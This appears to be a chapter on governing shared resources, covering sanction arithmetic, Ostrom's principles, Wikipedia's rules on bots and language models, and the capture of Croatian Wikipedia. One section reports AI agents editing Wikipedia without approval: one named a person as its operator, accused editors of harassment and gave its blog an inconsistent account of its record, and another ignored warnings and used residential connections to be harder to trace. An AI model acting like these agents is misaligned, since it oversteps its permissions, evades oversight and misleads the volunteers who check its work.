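Suppose a farmer gains 10 by taking water out of turn and the guards catch one theft in five, so *p* is 0.2. To deter the theft, 0.2 × *F* must exceed 10, so the penalty must exceed 50, five times the water's value. If a farmer who is caught must also give up the stolen water, the theft yields a gain only four times in five, and any penalty above 40 is enough.

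Better detection allows milder penalties. A penalty just above 20 would be enough if the guards caught half of all thefts, but it would have to exceed 500 if they caught one in fifty, and that might be more than the farmer owned. Monitoring and penalties can therefore partly replace each other, and a group with alert neighbours can be lenient.

The same arithmetic applies to the tenants and their supplier. Suppose the association pays 600 a year for the chatbot, and the supplier can save 5,000 by moving all its customers to a cheaper model. Even if the association notices the change at once, so that *p* is 1, it can withhold at most 600. A federation of several hundred associations could threaten to withhold far more than 5,000.

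A community that followed the inequality exactly would charge 51 for a first offence. Many start much lower, as the Valencian canals did, partly because both people and software can wrongly accuse members of breaking a rule. Suppose five of a hundred members break a rule in a month, and the checks catch one of them. If the checks also wrongly flag 2 percent of the other 95, about two innocent people are accused as well. Two of the three people facing a fine of 51 would then be innocent. A reminder would do them little harm and give them a chance to explain.

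A small fine is also about as reassuring as a large one to members who, like the irrigators, obey as long as others do. Leniency keeps people in the group as well. If a volunteer leaves in anger over a fine of 51, the remaining members have to do the years of unpaid work that the volunteer would have done.

Small first penalties can still deter people if the penalties rise for repeat offences. In 1806 the commoners of Raalterwoold, in the Netherlands, set fines for collecting manure without permission at 2 guilders for the first offence, 6 for the second and 12 for each one after that. If they caught one offender in five, the first fine alone would deter only people who stood to gain less than 0.40 guilders, while the 12-guilder fine would deter anyone who stood to gain less than 2.40. A first offender who thought ahead would also have considered the higher fines for repeat offences.

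### How often commons used rising penalties

The Raalterwoold rule comes from *Taking sanctioning seriously* (De Moor, Farjam and colleagues, 2021), which examines centuries of written rules from 24 commons in the Netherlands, Spain and England. De Moor and colleagues expected most rules to carry a penalty, since researchers generally treat penalties as essential. Fewer than half did in the Netherlands and Spain, compared with 79 percent in England. Graduated sanctions were rarer still, with a share of 7 percent in the Dutch records, 1 percent in the Spanish and zero in the English.

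De Moor and colleagues suggest that Dutch and Spanish commoners needed fewer threats because they had more say over their rules, whereas in England the manor court made the rules and punished offenders. People who had argued about a rule at a meeting would understand the reason for it and perhaps feel more responsible for keeping it. The comparison covers only three countries, which also differed in soil, landlords and courts.

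Spanish commons often varied the fine with the circumstances, so a theft at night might carry a higher fine than one by day. Officials could face higher fines than ordinary members. At Raalterwoold in 1704, anyone who grazed sheep or cut turf in a closed area owed two gold guilders, and a sworn member who failed to report the offence owed four times as much. An AI tool's reviewers could also have a duty to report offences, though a fourfold fine would probably deter people from volunteering.

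The rarity of rising fines is some evidence against Ostrom's fifth principle, graduated sanctions, but it doesn't refute it. Written rules leave out the private warnings or snubs that may have come before any fine, so in some villages the written fine may have been the second or third step. De Moor and colleagues also chose commons that had lasted a long time, so their records can't show whether commons without graduated sanctions were more likely to collapse.

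### Fines in the laboratory

In a laboratory, experimenters can introduce fines in one group but not another and compare the results. Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner reported an influential series of such experiments in *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992). Students in groups of eight divided tokens between a private investment with a steady return and a shared one that paid less per token as the group put more into it. Each student had a reason to put too much into the shared investment, as Hardin's herders did to add cows.

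Groups of students who could neither talk nor fine one another earned about 21 percent of the most they could have made from the shared investment. Groups that could not talk but could pay a fee to fine one another earned 37 percent, or 9 percent after subtracting the fees and fines. Groups that talked once and then adopted a system of fines earned 93 percent, or 90 percent after these costs. Those that talked but decided against fines earned 56 percent.

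The gap between 93 and 56 may not be the effect of choosing one's own penalties, because the groups decided for themselves whether to have fines. Students who vote for fines may already be more determined to cooperate, and they might have done better than the others even without the fines. The results for groups that couldn't talk are easier to interpret, and they show that people can waste most of what they gain from cooperation on punishing each other. Later experiments have consistently found that talking helps. Groups that can keep talking usually keep cooperating, but the effect of a single conversation tends to fade.

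Van Klingeren and Buskens (2024) tested Ostrom's fifth principle more directly in *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources*. They compared graduated penalties, which depended on a player's record of past offences, with strict ones. They also varied whether the experimenter imposed the system or the players chose it. Graduated penalties sustained cooperation better in the long term. The evidence in favour of letting players choose was only partial. However, a laboratory experiment is very short compared with the life of a canal, and the players would not have to live as neighbours afterwards.

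In an experiment by Van Miltenburg and colleagues, a single individual, a majority or a unanimous group could impose punishments and rewards. People contributed most to the common fund when individuals could act alone, less under majority rule, and least when everybody had to agree. Groups often failed to reach agreement, so nothing happened to people who contributed little. This suggests that the tenants should let one officer send reminders without a full committee meeting for each one.

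In *State or Nature?* (Kamei, Putterman and Tyran, 2014), participants voted on whether to use formal or informal sanctions and designed the formal ones themselves. The formal schemes were popular and worked well if they cost nothing to set up. Real communities have to spend at least some time in meetings to set up theirs.

### When punishment goes wrong

Individuals who can punish at will may punish the wrong people. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter tested this in 16 cities for *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008). Groups of four decided how much to contribute to a common fund, and members could then pay to reduce one another's earnings. People in Boston and Copenhagen mostly punished those who had given little, but many in Muscat and Athens also punished members who had given as much as the punisher or more. Some of this was probably revenge for earlier punishment.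 In several cities, the option to punish did not raise contributions. Punishing cooperators was more common where norms of civic cooperation and the rule of law were weak.

*The perils of peer punishment*, a field experiment with a common-pool game, found that people who were punished unfairly then took more from the pool. The punishments involved no money, and they worked less well because the participants didn't all agree that people should limit what they took. The same might happen in an online group if members could flag each other's prompts before agreeing on what counted as misuse.

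Electing someone to do the punishing may help. In an experiment by the economist Ernst Fehr and a co-author, participants could move between groups with different rules. They favoured groups where members agreed on a norm before punishing each other and groups where an elected judge did the punishing. The judges almost never punished cooperators. An elected judge can also act without waiting for a majority, which avoids the deadlock that van Miltenburg and colleagues observed. Valencia's syndics were similarly elected by the landowners who could vote, and they made decisions quickly.

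Another risk is that rules imposed from outside can weaken people's concern for their group. In *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out* (2000), Juan-Camilo Cárdenas, John Stranlund and Cleve Willis described a game they ran in three Colombian villages. Players in groups of eight decided how much time to spend collecting firewood, knowing that too much collecting would spoil the local water supply. Some groups could talk between rounds. Others couldn't talk but faced an outside limit on collecting, with a small chance of inspection and a fine. Standard theory predicted that the limit would help a little. People under the limit cut back at first but soon began to collect more, and the groups that could talk did better. The researchers concluded that the rule had crowded out concern for the group, so that people came to weigh only their own gain from collecting more against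 the chance of being fined.

Later experiments with weakly enforced limits have had mixed results, so crowding out is not inevitable. Outsiders also initiated the six-country trials, where monitoring helped. One possible reason is that these outsiders brought information and paid local people to collect it, whereas the Colombian limit came with only the threat of a fine. If so, a city or federation would do better to give the tenants test questions and money for reviewers than to impose a rule with a penalty.

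### Which findings have the strongest evidence

Of the three features, monitoring has the best causal evidence. Researchers assigned it at random in hundreds of real communities and then measured its effects on water and trees. The effect was modest, and it came from a package that also included training and incentives. The trials didn't compare monitors who answered to residents with monitors who answered to someone else, so the very strong result for accountable monitors in the 2010 review remains a correlation.

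Collective choice comes second, by a small margin. Experimenters have studied it in several forms, including self-chosen fines and elected judges, and most of the results are favourable. But groups that choose a rule often differ from groups that don't, and when van Klingeren and Buskens deliberately varied whether groups chose their system, they found only part of the benefit. People seem to respond more strongly to penalties under a system they chose, but groups with an imposed system can sometimes do equally well overall by punishing more.

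Graduated sanctions have the weakest support. The laboratory comparison with strict penalties tests them directly, but it is a single experiment, and European records show that many commons lasted for centuries with few written rules that raised fines for repeat offences. The case for starting small rests more on the harm that mistakes can do, which is easy to see in a group of volunteers. An association that sends a reminder before suspending anybody loses very little if the reminder has no effect. Checking the chatbot's answers takes time every month, but the association has better grounds to expect a benefit from it.

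## Wikipedia's rules for bots and language models

Volunteer editors of the English-language Wikipedia have been checking automated tools for about two decades. These tools include bots, programs that edit pages without a person approving each change. Volunteers write most of the bots. Since late 2022, editors have also had to deal with large language models such as ChatGPT, which outside companies build and anyone can use. The community can decide whether a bot may run but has no say in how ChatGPT works, so its rules on language models mainly govern what editors do with the output.

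In 2007 Fernanda Viégas, Martin Wattenberg and Matthew McKeon, then at IBM, used Ostrom's work on commons to study how Wikipedia editors pick "featured articles", the ones they consider the site's best. They found that Wikipedia, though known for letting anyone edit, had hundreds of rules and well-defined procedures that its users had written. The rules were also wiki pages, so editors could discuss and amend them much as they did articles.

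Wikipedia's volunteers have limited time to check what others add. Wikipedia's page on large language models describes an informal social contract under which editors put real effort into their contributions so that others don't have to clean up after them. A chatbot makes that contract easy to break, because someone can paste in a page of text within a minute and leave another editor to spend an hour checking it against its sources.

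### How a bot gets permission

A volunteer who writes a bot to repair dead links in footnotes files a public request before running it on any articles. The request describes the task, how often the bot will run, roughly how many pages it will change and whether a person will supervise it. Any editor can comment. A member of the Bot Approvals Group, experienced volunteers whom other editors choose in open discussion, may then allow a short trial, often of about 50 edits. The volunteer posts the results, and anyone can inspect each edit.

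If the trial goes well, a member of the group approves the task and another volunteer official marks the account as a bot. The request, the objections and the decision stay in a public archive. Approval covers only the task described, so an operator who wants the link-repairing bot to also correct spelling has to apply again.

The operator remains responsible for everything the bot does. If the bot starts deleting good links, any administrator (a volunteer with the power to block accounts and delete pages) can block it at once. Blocking a bot before investigating does little harm, because editors can reverse the bad edits and an administrator can lift the block once the operator has fixed the code. The tenants' association had trouble working out whether to sanction a member, the chatbot or the supplier. Wikipedia avoids much of that trouble by naming a responsible person before the tool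 starts work.

Editors can also reopen a decision after approving a bot. In a debate in Wikipedia's *Village pump (policy)/Archive 179*, they voted on whether a bot that replaced outdated HTML tags should continue. The editor who called the vote argued that every major browser still supported the tags, and that the bot was making millions of trivial edits that clogged people's watchlists, the lists of recent changes to pages they follow. The complaint was that the bot wasted other people's attention even if it worked correctly.

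Some approved bots use machine learning. ClueBot NG, which has run since 2010, estimates how likely each new edit is to be vandalism and reverses those that score above a threshold. Its operators set the threshold to keep wrongful reversals rare, so the bot leaves a good deal of vandalism for people to catch. Editors can report wrongful reversals of their work. The bot also sends vandals increasingly stern warnings and eventually reports persistent offenders to administrators, which is close to Ostrom's graduated sanctions, with software doing the routine part. According to Information Age's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles*, editors often use AI-based tools against vandalism, so the later restrictions on language models did not come from people who objected to automation in general.

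### Drafts, a short rule and its replacement

After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, editors began drafting a policy on language models. The draft grew long and covered many uses, and in 2023 editors declined to adopt it. It remains available as an essay, Wikipedia's term for advice that nobody has to follow. Guidelines are more binding, though editors may make exceptions to them.

For the next two years, editors agreed more easily on how to remove bad AI text than on when people could use AI. Deleting an article normally requires a seven-day discussion. In August 2025, editors let administrators skip the discussion for pages that were obviously machine-generated and that no human had checked, according to heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*. One reviewer quoted in *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content* supported the change because reviewers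 were "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts".

A general rule followed on 24 November 2025. Willison (2025) reproduced its two sentences. The first said that language models could be useful but were not good at creating entirely new articles. The second read: "Large language models should not be used to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch." An editor who pasted ten AI-written paragraphs into an existing article would not clearly have broken this rule. The rule also didn't specify how much human work an article needed before it no longer counted as generated "from scratch".

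Some editors soon proposed a more substantial version. It failed, but the editor who summed up the discussion recorded a consensus for better guidelines in the same spirit. Ellia Lebleu, an administrator who edits as Chaotic Enby, then wrote another draft with help from WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of volunteers who find and repair AI-generated text. Editors accepted it on 20 March 2026.

Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models prohibits "the use of LLMs to generate or rewrite article content", with two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing and adopt some after checking them, as long as the model adds no content of its own. They may also use a model to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia if they follow separate guidance on translation. A model asked only for smoother prose might still change "the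 drug may prevent relapse" to "the drug prevents relapse". The guideline warns about such changes, but people will notice them only if they compare the new sentence with the source.

News reports give different counts of the vote. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* gives 40 to 2, while others give 44 to 2. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) mentions only a discussion among more than 40 editors. On either count, fewer than 50 people voted, two of them against.

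Earlier drafts failed, Lebleu said, because contributors had long agreed that something should change but not on how, according to Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use* (2026). Some drafts had seemed too vague to them and others too rigid. The March text, which passed, was stricter than the November one because it also covered existing articles, but it was narrower than a general policy on AI. It left approved bots and vandalism detectors alone and did not rule out future tools, so editors who valued those tools could support it, as could editors who wanted chatbots kept away from articles entirely. Hannah Clover, a former Wikimedian of the Year, told Adair that the rule was good because it was simple and clear. David Lovett, another veteran editor, liked its spirit but didn't think it was strict enough.

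The circumstances had also changed. Lebleu told 404 Media that more and more reports to administrators concerned language models, that editors were overwhelmed, and that the remaining optimists had become worried. For this reason alone, a broader draft might have done better in March 2026 than in 2023. The wording and the mood changed together, so it's unclear from the vote which mattered more. But a community in a similar position could follow the same steps. Wikipedia's editors adopted a short rule they could agree on, recorded their support for better guidelines when the next draft failed, and passed a fuller rule within four months of the first.

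### From a suspicious sentence to a block

WikiProject AI Cleanup began in 2023 and had over 200 registered volunteers when The Decoder compared Wikipedia's language editions in *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content*. Its members look for suspicious text and check it, but they have no special powers and use the same procedures as any other editor.

Checking has become harder. Early chatbot text often contained leftovers such as an offer to rewrite the answer. In an interview that *IEEE Spectrum* published in October 2026, Lebleu said that volunteers now also examine editing histories and check whether citations support the claims. A Taiwanese account of this work, 林 (2026), *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*, describes AI-written passages in an article about the beetle *Estola albosignata*. The passages cited real publications in German and French, so testing only whether the links worked would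 not have revealed a problem. But the publications were off the subject, and the French one concerned a different species.

The project's guide suggests that volunteers first look for odd wording or formatting, then open the sources. If the sources don't support the text, the volunteer checks the contributor's other recent contributions, because someone who pasted one chatbot answer has often pasted several. The volunteer then talks to the contributor and, if the evidence is uncertain, can ask how they wrote the passage. Cases too large for one volunteer go to a public noticeboard.

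Editors can respond in several ways, and they don't have to try each one before moving to the next:

| Response | What prompts it | Who acts | How someone can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question or warning | Suspicious wording, or sources that don't fit | Any editor | Reply on the talk page |
| Removing a passage | Claims that the sources don't support | Any editor | Discuss it, or restore it with proper sources |
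| Speedy deletion | Clear traces of unchecked machine text | An administrator | Object on the talk page, or ask for a review afterwards |
| Presumptive removal | A history of AI use by the contributor | Any editor, or an administrator for a whole page | Check the text and take responsibility for it |
| Block | Continued misuse, or an unapproved bot | An administrator | Appeal on the account's talk page |

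Warnings usually come in four levels, from a friendly explanation to a final notice that a block will follow. An administrator can skip some levels when an account is doing damage quickly.

Speedy deletion requires fairly specific evidence, such as a leftover chatbot reply, strange markup or references to works that don't exist. The administrator should first rule out ordinary explanations such as a typing error or a dead link. A single faulty citation isn't enough, and neither is a high score from an AI detector. Under the March guideline, editors also need more evidence than writing style before they sanction someone, because some humans write like language models.

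This protects innocent contributors, but it makes cleanup slow. If someone adds 200 AI-written passages and each takes ten minutes to check, a volunteer would need more than 33 hours to review what may have taken an afternoon to add. To correct this imbalance, Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content lets others remove a whole series of a person's contributions without reviewing each one, once there is good evidence that the person has a history of using AI.

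Before editors remove a contributor's text in bulk, the contributor must have been blocked for AI use, become inactive, or admitted using AI and agreed to the cleanup. If none of these applies, editors at a noticeboard must agree that bulk removal is appropriate. A blocked contributor must have had time to appeal, usually about a week, and no appeal can be in progress. The text must also match the timing and pattern of edits that were very likely AI-generated. Text older than ChatGPT's release is very unlikely to qualify.

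An editor can propose deleting a whole page if the contributor is its only significant author. The page then gets five more days, and if nobody removes the notice, an uninvolved administrator checks that the conditions are met and deletes the page. Any editor can reverse a removal, before or after deletion, by checking the content and its sources and fixing what is wrong, so the work of checking shifts to whoever wants to keep the text.

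The rule for inactive contributors is less generous than the rest. It counts anyone with five or fewer article edits in the past 30 days as inactive, which could easily include a volunteer on a long holiday. That volunteer might return to find sound work deleted along with the AI text. The other conditions make this less likely, and deleted pages can be recovered, but it would still be discouraging to learn of an investigation this way.

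Since 24 September 2026, English Wikipedia has also tried to catch chatbot text before publication. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, built a feature for the site's visual editor that can recognise long passages pasted from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot or DeepSeek. According to 林, it relies on source information included with the pasted text. The contributor sees a reminder and must either remove the passage or give a reason for keeping it. Retyping the passage would avoid the reminder. But for newcomers who don't know the rule, a reminder before publication is gentler than a later warning from a stranger.

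These rules don't cover AI-generated text that enters Wikipedia through its sources. LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (November 2026) reported that Wikipedia had traced more than 30,000 references and footnotes to 2,187 French-language news sites. These were among roughly 20,000 sites that the French publication Next had identified as largely AI-generated. A contributor who writes without AI can still introduce a chatbot's mistake by citing one of these sites in good faith.

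### Whether there is less AI text than before

Wiki Education, an American non-profit that helps university classes write Wikipedia articles, ran every new article from its programmes since 2022 through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. The detector flagged 178 of 3,078 articles, or 5.8 percent, according to *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*. The share was presumably higher in later terms, because the period begins before ChatGPT existed. The writers had instructors and training, so the figure may not represent Wikipedia as a whole.

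Detectors are more useful here for deciding what to read first. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* explains that the organisation uses the detector Pangram because flagged text is very likely to fail verification, which means the cited sources don't support it. Since mid-2025, Wiki Education has told participants never to paste chatbot text into Wikipedia, and it discourages even the translation and copyediting that the March guideline allows.

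If detectors flagged fewer new pages in late 2026 than in late 2025, that by itself would not show that the guideline worked, because the count of flagged pages can fall while the amount of AI text stays the same. Suppose contributors create 1,000 pages in a month, 60 of them with a chatbot. A detector that catches 80 percent of AI pages and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest will flag about 57 pages in total. If people then learn to disguise the text, or newer models produce text that is harder to recognise, and the detector catches only 40 percent of AI pages, it will flag about 33, a drop of two-fifths, even though the number of AI-written pages is still 60.

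A researcher who samples the pages that exist in December will also miss those that administrators deleted in October, so faster cleanup can look like people submitting better pages. The speedy-deletion rule came seven months before the March guideline, and the paste reminder came six months after it. Either could have changed what people submitted. A better study would include deleted pages and have people check a random sample without knowing when each page appeared. It could also compare language editions that adopted similar rules at different times.

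### An agent that never applied

In early March 2026, shortly before the guideline passed, a new account called TomWikiAssist began editing pages about AI safety and long-term forecasting. It created several articles, including one on Long Bets, a site for public wagers about the future. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the article was good enough to pass a casual review. But volunteers who check new pages recognised the style as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March.

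The account then posted a statement that it was an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision. It ran on Anthropic's model Claude and a program called OpenClaw. The account also promised to take responsibility for the accuracy of everything it added. This promise was empty because an agent has no reputation to lose and no free time to give up to correct mistakes. Wikipedia's bot rules require a human operator for this reason. No one had requested approval for TomWikiAssist, and its new articles broke the guideline of November 2025. An editor blocked the account.

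Blocked accounts can usually still write on their own talk pages so that their owners can appeal. When an editor asked about the agent's purpose several days later, it replied at length and named a person as its operator. Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing other contributors' identities, and editors could not be sure the name was correct. The agent later posted a complaint accusing editors of incivility and harassment, and asked someone uninvolved to file it formally. It then lost access to the talk page as well.

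The agent's blog posts gave an inconsistent account of these events. In one post, quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook*, the agent conceded that it had not applied for approval and called the block "fair", but also objected to the questioning. The post described weeks of accurate editing before anyone intervened, whereas The Wikipedian dates the account's first edits to the same week as the flag. The blog also said that a person had told the agent to edit Wikipedia, but that the agent chose the articles and made changes without human approval. An edit history is better evidence of what an AI tool did than the tool's own account.

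Editors had been debating such agents since mid-February, in a thread with more than 140 comments from over 36 participants. Some thought the existing rule on "bot-like" editing already covered agents. Others replied that the rule assumed bots edit quickly and in bulk, while an agent can work at a human pace. On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which ignored warnings and used residential internet connections that made it harder to trace. It was also blocked. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that OpenAI's agents also attempted edits in 2026 without the required disclosure and approval.

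These cases show how much bot approval depends on operators wanting it. A volunteer who has spent years on Wikipedia will file the request and wait for the trial, because a block would matter to them. Someone who starts an agent as an experiment loses little when its account is blocked, and can open another. The farmers of Valencia could recognise each other at the gate, but a block on Wikipedia affects only the account unless editors can connect it to a person, and privacy rules rightly limit how far editors may go to make that connection.

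### The Foundation and the other language editions

The editors write Wikipedia's content rules, but the Wikimedia Foundation owns the servers and develops the software, so it could in principle introduce an AI tool that the editors don't want. It came close in June 2025 with an experiment that would have placed AI-generated summaries at the top of articles for readers who opted in. Editors objected strongly, many because they feared it would damage Wikipedia's reputation, and the Foundation paused the experiment (Data Phoenix, *Wikipedia bans LLM usage for article rewriting and generation*).

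The editors had no formal veto. In 2014, when German administrators tried to switch off a new image viewer, the Foundation created a type of page protection that only its staff could override. It withdrew this power the following year after a long dispute. The editors' influence comes from their unpaid work, without which the Foundation would have no encyclopedia to host. Even without a written agreement, a community that makes most of what the platform offers can object much more effectively than a small customer such as the tenants' association.

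The Foundation also consulted editors about the summaries too late, learning what they thought after it had designed the experiment. The operator of a small link-repairing bot, by contrast, has to describe the task and hear objections before the bot's first trial edit. The Foundation still intends to use AI, and its strategy for 2025 to 2028 describes AI as an aid to research, error detection and work against vandalism. The paste reminder fits that approach better than the machine-written summaries did.

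Each language edition writes its own content rules within the Foundation's terms. In February 2026, German editors voted for a ban that heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* calls comprehensive, though it too has exceptions, including some machine translation. Almost two-thirds of the participants supported it. According to The Decoder, several opponents argued that such a far-reaching decision should have required a two-thirds majority, which the ban narrowly missed. In the terms of Ostrom's school, they were disputing the collective-choice rule (the voting threshold) as well as the operational rule (the ban), and a threshold is much easier to settle before anyone knows the result.

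English Wikipedia usually has no fixed threshold. An experienced editor who stayed out of the discussion judges whether the arguments show a consensus. With only two opponents in March, nobody had much reason to question that judgement, but a result like the German one would have made the outcome depend more on one person's judgement. The Chinese edition was at an earlier stage. Its page for an AI cleanup project dates from 29 September 2026 and was still a placeholder in October, while a related project was still being planned or proposed.

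This independence lets editors suit their rules to the volunteers they have. A small edition may depend heavily on translation and have few people to check it, so copying the English exceptions could be a mistake. Independence can also leave a small edition with no protection from its own administrators, as happened on Croatian Wikipedia.

### A few dozen voters

The University of Edinburgh's *Wikipedia at 24* (2025) quotes a figure of more than 250 million Wikipedia views a day. More than 100,000 accounts edit the English edition in a typical month. Fewer than 50 people decided how those contributors may use language models, which is less than one person for every 2,000 accounts.

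The small number of voters is less of a problem than it looks. If they had been a random sample of editors, a result of 40 to 2 would suggest, with the usual 95 percent confidence, that more than four-fifths of all editors agreed. A few thousand more votes would have made the estimate more precise without changing the outcome. But the voters chose to take part. Editors who follow policy debates are more likely to have spent time removing fake references, while someone who uses a chatbot to write in a second language may never have heard of the discussion. The sample could therefore be badly skewed, and adding more people of the same kind would not have fixed that.

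It is reasonable to argue that the cleaners should have extra influence, because they do the work that the rule is meant to reduce, and Ostrom's second principle links what people get from a commons to what they put in. Anyone could join the discussion without owning land or paying a fee, so it was more open than the assemblies of Valencia's landowners. The decision is also easy to revisit. Newcomers who found the copyediting exception too strict could propose a change next month without first winning an election.

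However, an open meeting tends to favour people who know about it. Alzira's canal assembly was open to every landowner, but a few men still ran it. A newcomer to Wikipedia has to find the right page, learn its conventions and argue with people who have been doing this for 15 years. The most active editors could reduce the problem by notifying the people a proposal would affect, such as translators and recent contributors who had received an AI warning. They could also set a date to review the rule, after those people have had some experience with it.

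Readers have no vote unless they become editors, which most never will, but they are the ones harmed if a false claim about a medicine stays on a page for a month. They might also lose useful articles if the rule discourages people who would have checked a model's draft carefully. The 40 or so supporters had good reason to think about false claims, which they dealt with every week, but nobody in the discussion would have seen the articles that careful contributors decided not to write.

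## Croatian Wikipedia and the capture of local rules

Croatian Wikipedia had the same freedom to write its own rules that English editors later used to restrict AI text. From about 2011 to 2020, a small group of administrators controlled the edition, filled it with far-right accounts of history and blocked editors who objected. This is a case of capture, in which a faction takes over a community's rules or enforcement and uses them for its own ends. The edition had elections, local policies and penalties, so someone using a checklist of good institutions might have thought it was healthy.

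### How the group took over

*Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2024) gives the fullest account and draws on interviews with 15 people, nine of them editors of the Croatian or Serbian edition. The Croatian edition opened in 2003, but its founders became much less active between 2005 and 2007, and a second generation of administrators replaced them. On Wikipedia, a "bureaucrat" is a user who can appoint and remove administrators. For a time, the second generation's leader was almost the only active bureaucrat, and contributors who wanted a post needed a personal connection to the leader's circle.

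Another prominent administrator set up private Discord and Telegram channels where the group agreed on its positions before presenting them to everyone else. According to a steward (a volunteer elected to help run all the editions), this administrator also installed friends as administrators and chose two checkusers, who can see technical data that show whether one person is running several accounts. The steward said one of the checkusers later fabricated data to try to clear the administrator of abuse.

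The group also used fake accounts to rig elections. Suppose 30 editors vote and 8 belong to the group. The group would normally lose by 22 to 8, but if each of its members runs two extra accounts, it has 24 votes and wins. Checkusers were the users best placed to detect the fraud.

The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas* quotes the Wikimedia Foundation's 2021 assessment, which described the group as apparently "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies". Such a group can take over a small project without much planning. In 2014, fewer than two dozen editors made more than 100 edits a month on Croatian Wikipedia, so ten determined friends would have been a large share of its regular editors.

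### What happened to articles and opponents

One of the worst articles was about Jasenovac, a concentration camp run by the Ustaše, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia as a Nazi puppet state during the Second World War. Between 2017 and 2020, the Croatian article called it a "collection and labor camp". It gave the low death tolls claimed by Holocaust deniers the same weight as historians' estimates. The English, German, French and Spanish editions all called Jasenovac a concentration and extermination camp.

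Editors who tried to correct this kind of content risked being blocked. One editor told Kharazian and colleagues that an administrator had blocked someone for pointing out the edition's far-right bias and had justified the block with a policy against hate speech. Another said administrators watched for their edits on LGBT subjects and kept deleting them over small points of language or style.

The group had little need to change the rules, because Croatian Wikipedia's editors had never written the ones that would have restrained the group. The site had no policy on when administrators could block people. Its page on administrators quoted Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales as saying that they should not be treated as all-powerful, but as late as June 2021 the page gave no procedure for removing one.

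Formally, the edition met several of Ostrom's design principles. Users elected the officials and did the monitoring, and outside authorities mostly left them alone. But the checkusers were loyal to the administrators they should have been checking. A blocked editor could not appeal to an independent body within the edition and could only hope that another administrator would object. The wider Wikimedia movement reviewed complaints, but for years this had little effect. There were too few active editors outside the group to outvote it or take over its work.

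### Why the neighbouring editions fared better

Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian speakers can generally understand one another, but each language has its own Wikipedia, and an older Serbo-Croatian edition serves them all. In the Foundation's assessment, an anonymous outside expert partly blamed this split. *Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021), an article in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper The Signpost, reports the expert's argument that separate editions let people sort themselves by political viewpoint and lose the disagreement that normally improves articles. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Serbian and Bosnian editions came out of the same split and nobody took them over completely.

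| Edition | Articles | Active editors, monthly average since 2016 | Devices used by readers, monthly average since 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian | 213,000 | 181 | 4 million |
| Serbian | 662,000 | 318 | 4 million |
| Bosnian | 90,000 | 44 | 1 million |
| Serbo-Croatian | 457,000 | 40 | 2 million |

Kharazian and colleagues propose that three conditions together made capture likely. The first is that the edition was worth capturing, because it had many readers and its audience cared about national history. This helps explain why nationalists left the Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions alone. The Bosnian edition had few readers, and one editor described the Serbo-Croatian edition as a place for "outcasts" from the other editions.

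The Serbian edition was about as attractive a target as the Croatian one, but it differed on the other two conditions, a closed leadership and a reliance on personal relationships instead of written rules. In its early days, anyone who stayed and edited for a month could become an administrator, and after two months a bureaucrat. These low requirements brought in people with different politics, split roughly evenly between liberals and right-wingers by one editor's estimate, and no faction became dominant, despite the apparent risk of infiltration. The edition also had a written procedure for removing administrators. Voters in administrator elections needed an account at least three months old and some recent edits, which made fake accounts less useful. A local non-profit, Wikimedia Serbia, brought the project more outside attention.

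In the model, a valuable target runs the highest risk of capture when its leadership is closed and its rules are informal. The risk is low when leadership is open and rules are formal, and moderate when only one of these protections is in place.

The explanation is plausible, but it rests mainly on one captured edition. The researchers don't speak the languages fluently and held the interviews in English, mostly with people who already saw capture as a threat. Two former Croatian administrators accused of playing key roles did not reply. Some of the supposed causes may also be results of the capture. The researchers found the rules missing in 2021, after a decade in which the people in charge had no reason to write any. Several interviewees said that hostile treatment had driven editors away, so capture probably also lowered the Croatian figure of 181.

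Events in 2026 also make the Serbian edition look less secure. *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias* (Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier, 2026) reports that on 30 March the Foundation banned at least six of the edition's administrators and most active editors from all Wikimedia projects. The Foundation gave no public reasons. Magazines in Belgrade had accused the edition of nationalist and pro-government bias, but an experienced editor said that the six included both supporters and opponents of the government and did not seem to act together. The edition had over 704,000 articles and only ten active administrators. Open leadership in the early years evidently didn't guarantee enough administrators two decades later.

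### Elite capture in village forests

Capture also happens offline, among people who know each other. Over the past few decades, many governments have handed control of forests to local groups, partly because they hoped villagers would manage them better than distant officials did. Richer or better-connected villagers may then take most of the timber and firewood, a pattern researchers call elite capture.

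Persha and Andersson (2014), in *Elite Capture Risk and Mitigation in Decentralized Forest Governance Regimes*, studied 174 community groups using 56 forests in four countries. They compared harvests before and after decentralisation to see how evenly each community shared the benefits. After decentralisation, communities made more of their own rules, but the risk of elite capture was significantly higher and grew over time.

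The risk was substantially lower where an outside organisation had helped set up the local forest institution. These organisations may have preferred villages that were already fairly equal, since the researchers did not assign them at random. But early help plausibly matters, because a rule for removing the chair is easier to write before anyone has become attached to the job. On Croatian Wikipedia, effective outside help came only after the group had been in control for years.

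*Elite Capture and Forest Governance in India*, a dissertation based on three local governments and a larger dataset, adds that elites took less where outside programmes specifically targeted the poor, and also where independent people or groups constantly challenged those elites. Support offered to "the community" in general can end up with the people who already run it.

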